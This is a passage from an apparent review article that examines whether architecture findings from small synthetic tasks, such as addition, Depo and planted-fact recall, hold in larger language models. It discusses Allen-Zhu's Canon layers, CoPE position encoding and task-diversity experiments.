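Gradual measures can be useful even when researchers cannot convert them into whole-task scores. They show improvement while a model's exact-match score is still zero, and they let researchers compare models with less computation. In their tests, van Adrichem and colleagues ranked very similar models as accurately with one hinted attempt per problem as with five attempts without hints.

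Users and risk assessors both care whether a model completes whole tasks, but the success rates that matter to them often differ. A company that lets an agent handle payments may need it to complete 99% of payment runs without a lasting error, so a high score per step is not enough.

An attacker who uses a model to break into computers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. A test of 100 attempts would miss this ability more than a third of the time. A gradual measure is therefore most useful to a risk assessor while the whole-task score is still close to zero, but that is also when it is hardest to check how the measure converts into a success rate.

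## Small-task findings that were checked in larger models

Researchers also use small tasks to choose between network designs, hoping that the design that does better on the task will also do better in a large language model. To check this, they have to train the large model with each design, which few can afford. The checks for addition have been modest. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on their four formats, and *Shattered Compositionality* tracked the order of digits in one pretrained model. A much more thorough check comes from work that avoids long addition.

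### Five small tasks and a new layer

Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, objected to the usual academic way of comparing designs, which is to train models with about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text. At that scale, two runs that differ only in their random seed can score 2 to 4 points apart on a benchmark, and up to 9 points apart on one retrieval test, so a 2-point gain may be due to the seed rather than the design.

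Allen-Zhu instead trained much smaller networks, most of them under 100 million parameters, on five artificial tasks:

| Task | What the network has to do | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | follow up to 16 links through a shuffled list of pairs | reasoning depth |
| Brevo | list everything that one item depends on, in a valid order | reasoning breadth |
| Capo | remember facts from invented biographies | knowledge capacity |
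| Mano | work out sums such as 5 × 6 + (9 − 4), keeping the remainder after division by 23 | using stored knowledge |
| Lano | write strings that obey an ambiguous grammar | language structure |

In Depo, for example, the list might contain C→A, A→D, B→C and D→B. The third item after A is then C, and the network has to answer without writing out the steps. On tasks like these, one design can score 90% and another 5%, a difference far too large to be caused by the random seed.

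The main result was the Canon layer, which mixes information from neighbouring tokens. If hₜ is the list of numbers at position t, the layer replaces it with

hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

where each w is a list of learned weights that multiplies h entry by entry. A transformer can also get this information through attention, but it first has to learn where to look. Canon layers add less than half a percent to the parameters of a small network. On one version of Depo, an ordinary transformer scored almost zero at four links, while one with Canon layers got more than half of the eight-link questions right.

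Allen-Zhu presents this as faster learning and expects that an ordinary transformer could eventually do as well. In some runs, networks with and without Canon layers learned to follow one link equally quickly, but those with Canon layers then learned to follow two, four and eight links much sooner.

### What happened in larger models

At first the finding did not seem to carry over to larger models. Ordinary transformers with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, scored about the same with and without Canon layers. The layers clearly helped only weaker designs, such as transformers without positional encoding.

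Allen-Zhu (2026), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with 10 to 20 times as many tokens and better text. The 64 training runs used models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and each run at the largest size cost roughly $100,000. Sixteen of the runs compared eight pairs of transformers, with Canon layers in one model of each pair. The rest tested linear models, which compress the text so far into a memory of fixed size.

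| Finding on small tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve ordinary transformers | no clear gain | higher average score in all eight pairs |
| With Canon layers, a simple linear model matches a more elaborate one | matched, but within the noise | average scores within 0.3 points |
| Linear models retrieve facts from the text less reliably than transformers | smaller, less convincing gap | clear gap |
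| Linear models learn to follow several links more slowly | all models near chance | almost all models still near chance |

If Canon layers made no difference and the pairs were independent, the models with Canon layers would win all eight comparisons with probability 1/256. The pairs shared data and seeds, so they were not fully independent, but the direction of the effect is fairly secure.

Canon layers made reasoning two to four times deeper on the small tasks, but in larger models they raised the average score over 13 benchmarks by only 0.8 to 1.5 points. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, so a gain in reasoning depth would hardly show in the scores. A comparison of learning speed is closer to the original claim. The 8-billion-parameter transformer with Canon layers needed about 28% fewer training tokens to match the final MMLU score of the one without them. Allen-Zhu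 also changed how the transformer with Canon layers encodes position, so the saving reflects both changes.

One small-task conclusion did not hold in a larger model. Part 4.1 reported that adding Canon layers never hurts linear models, but the linear model Mamba2, at 1.3 billion parameters, scored 2 to 3 points lower on MMLU with Canon layers than without them throughout the second half of training.

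The finding about following several links remains unconfirmed. In the test of larger models, the prompt lists three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing scores 33%. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

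Allen-Zhu concludes that ordinary pretraining is a less sensitive test than the small tasks. That is reasonable for this question, since nobody can rank models that are all guessing. But someone could use the same argument to defend a small-task finding that is wrong for large models. Researchers could test the finding by adding two-step questions to the larger models' training text and measuring which designs learn from them sooner. Allen-Zhu recommends that developers include such examples early in pretraining.

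### Whether long addition is a good yardstick

Allen-Zhu chose the five tasks by four criteria. The tasks should be hard for small, shallow networks. They should require the network to reason internally, without writing out steps. They should not focus on inputs longer than those in training, because results on such inputs depend too much on the random seed and the order of the training data. Finally, they should test skills that matter in real use.

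Addition does poorly by these criteria. Two-layer networks can learn to resolve long carry chains, and length generalisation is one of the main things researchers test with sums. Allen-Zhu specifically rejects ten-digit addition, because a language model can pass such sums to a Python interpreter and because failures usually come from too few training examples.

These are good reasons not to choose a language model's design by how well it adds. They matter less to researchers who use addition to study how networks work, because they know the method and can check whether a network has learned it.

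Toy experiments can also test the effect of scarce data. Allen-Zhu gives the example of Llama 3 70B getting 452352 + 547647 wrong. The answer is 999,999, because the digits in every column add up to 9 and nothing carries. Only about one random six-digit sum in a million has this pattern, so the model may well have seen few like it. The sum is also one unit short of causing a carry through every column. With a small network, researchers can vary how many such sums it trains on and see whether the errors disappear.

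Results also depend on the seed outside length tests. On Mano, smaller networks sometimes beat larger ones even though Allen-Zhu tried two seeds and four learning rates. To deal with this, Allen-Zhu tested four network sizes at three levels of difficulty and reported the best run for each. Zhao and colleagues measured how often a design succeeds, which the best run does not show.

One length result did hold in the larger models. The transformers, trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, had to find a stated birth year among 5,000 tokens of other text. The ordinary ones scored at most 2.6%, while those with Canon layers and the changed position codes scored 27% to 70%.

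### Recall tests that stop separating models

*CoPE* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against relying on artificial tests. The paper compares three ways of encoding position in Llama 3 8B after further training on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. The usual method, RoPE, rotates pairs of numbers by angles that grow with position, and each pair turns at its own speed. The slowest pairs do not complete a turn within the original training length, so longer texts produce angles that did not occur in that training. Hard clipping removes the slowest rotations, while CoPE fades them out gradually.

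The researchers tested the models on artificial recall tasks, in which a model has to find a planted fact, and on more realistic tasks such as summarising long documents. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Test | Length in tokens | RoPE | Hard clipping | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted fact | 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One planted fact | 64,000 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| One planted fact | 256,000 | 60.5 | 57.0 | 78.5 |
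| Planted fact among decoys | 64,000 | 96.0 | 89.3 | 99.7 |
| Planted fact among decoys | 128,000 | 54.3 | 63.3 | 59.7 |
| Summaries | 64,000 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 30.9 |
| Summaries | 128,000 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 27.9 |
| Summaries | 256,000 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 32.4 |

At 64,000 tokens, the three methods looked equal on the simplest recall test, although CoPE's summaries scored almost three times as high as RoPE's. Another recall test was too hard to be useful at short lengths, with all three methods scoring 6.2% at 8,000 tokens and 12.8% at 16,000. Li and colleagues conclude that artificial tasks are poor substitutes for real ones.

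Their results support the narrower conclusion that a test can measure the wrong skill even when its scores are neither near zero nor near perfect. When the recall test was hard enough, it often did separate the methods. At 256,000 tokens, the test of finding one planted fact ranked the three methods in the same order as the summaries did, if we ignore the small gap between RoPE and hard clipping. The test with decoys did the same at 64,000 tokens. But at 128,000 tokens, the decoy test ranked hard clipping above CoPE, although CoPE's summaries were far better.

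Allen-Zhu found the same problem with planted facts. At 500 tokens, all models scored at least 99.4% on a test that hides an odd sentence about a "magic number" in ordinary text. When the models had to recall one of five birth years, some linear models fell to about 72%, while transformers stayed above 99%. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that the odd sentence stands out and a birth year does not. Both tests are artificial, so the choice of task matters more than whether it is artificial.

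This criticism applies most directly to using sums as a test of finished language models. Li and colleagues' models had not trained specifically on the recall tasks. In a toy experiment, the network does train on the task, and researchers can see how quickly it learns. But a random addition test on which every model scores 99.9% has the same fault, and harder carry chains serve the same purpose as decoys.

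### One task or sixteen

A network trained only on sums can devote all its weights and training to them, but a language model also has to learn many other things. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* tested how much this matters by training small four-layer transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks with whole numbers, such as addition, multiplication and finding remainders. Accuracy on addition, averaged over three seeds, was 86% with eight tasks and 35% with sixteen, a gap much larger than the variation between seeds.

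Every network trained for 20,000 steps of 64 examples, or 1.28 million examples in total. If the tasks came up equally often, a network with eight tasks trained on about 160,000 sums, and one with sixteen trained on about 80,000. Training on fewer sums is therefore an obvious explanation for the drop, but the additional tasks might also have interfered with addition or used weights that addition needed.

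The researchers checked the effect of practice only for a different skill, subtracting 1 from a number, which was not among the training tasks. After being given 20 examples, the trained eight-task network scored 72% and the sixteen-task network 21%. Training the sixteen-task network for twice as long, so that it saw each task as often as the eight-task network had, raised its score to 36%. Equal practice closed only about 30% of the gap. We cannot assume the same share applies to addition, because this test measured how well the networks picked up a new task.

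The researchers could learn more from networks they have already trained. If the sixteen-task network adds about as well as the eight-task one after twice the training, too little training explains most of the drop. If it still does much worse, the mixture of tasks is probably the cause.

The number of tasks also mattered less than which tasks they were. Removing "add 1" from the eight training tasks lowered the score on "subtract 1" from 72% to 17%, though it also changed how often the network saw the other tasks. Simple probes could recover more mathematical properties from the sixteen-task network than from those trained on fewer tasks, even though it was worse at addition than the eight-task network.

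Single-task experiments may therefore underestimate the training or network size needed for addition in a network that also learns other things. A comparison between two notations could be more likely to hold in such a network, because both would face the same competition from the other tasks, but this experiment used only one notation.

### When a small-task finding carries over

These cases are few, and one researcher ran most of the large training runs, so they support only tentative conditions for when small-task findings hold in larger models. Small tasks seem more reliable for finding which design is better than for estimating how much better it is. The direction of Canon's effect on transformers held at every size from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, but the small tasks gave no way to predict the 28% reduction in tokens.

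To help a larger model, a change that worked in a small one also has to provide something the larger model lacks. Canon layers helped Mamba2 least, apparently because its design already mixes neighbouring tokens. Similarly, reversing the answer's digits hardly helped Qwen-Math, which could already add short numbers.

A small-task finding can be checked in a larger model only if the training data give the model enough practice at the skill and the test can detect it. Allen-Zhu could confirm the difference in retrieving one fact because the transformers had learned that skill from ordinary text. Almost none of the models had learned to combine two facts, so the same experiment could not confirm the difference in that skill.

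The largest gap in this evidence on addition is the effect of training on other tasks. Researchers could repeat a single-task comparison of notations or designs with sums as a small part of a training mixture, once holding the total amount of training fixed and once holding the number of sums fixed. If the same notation or design performs better both times, its advantage does not depend on training the network only on addition.
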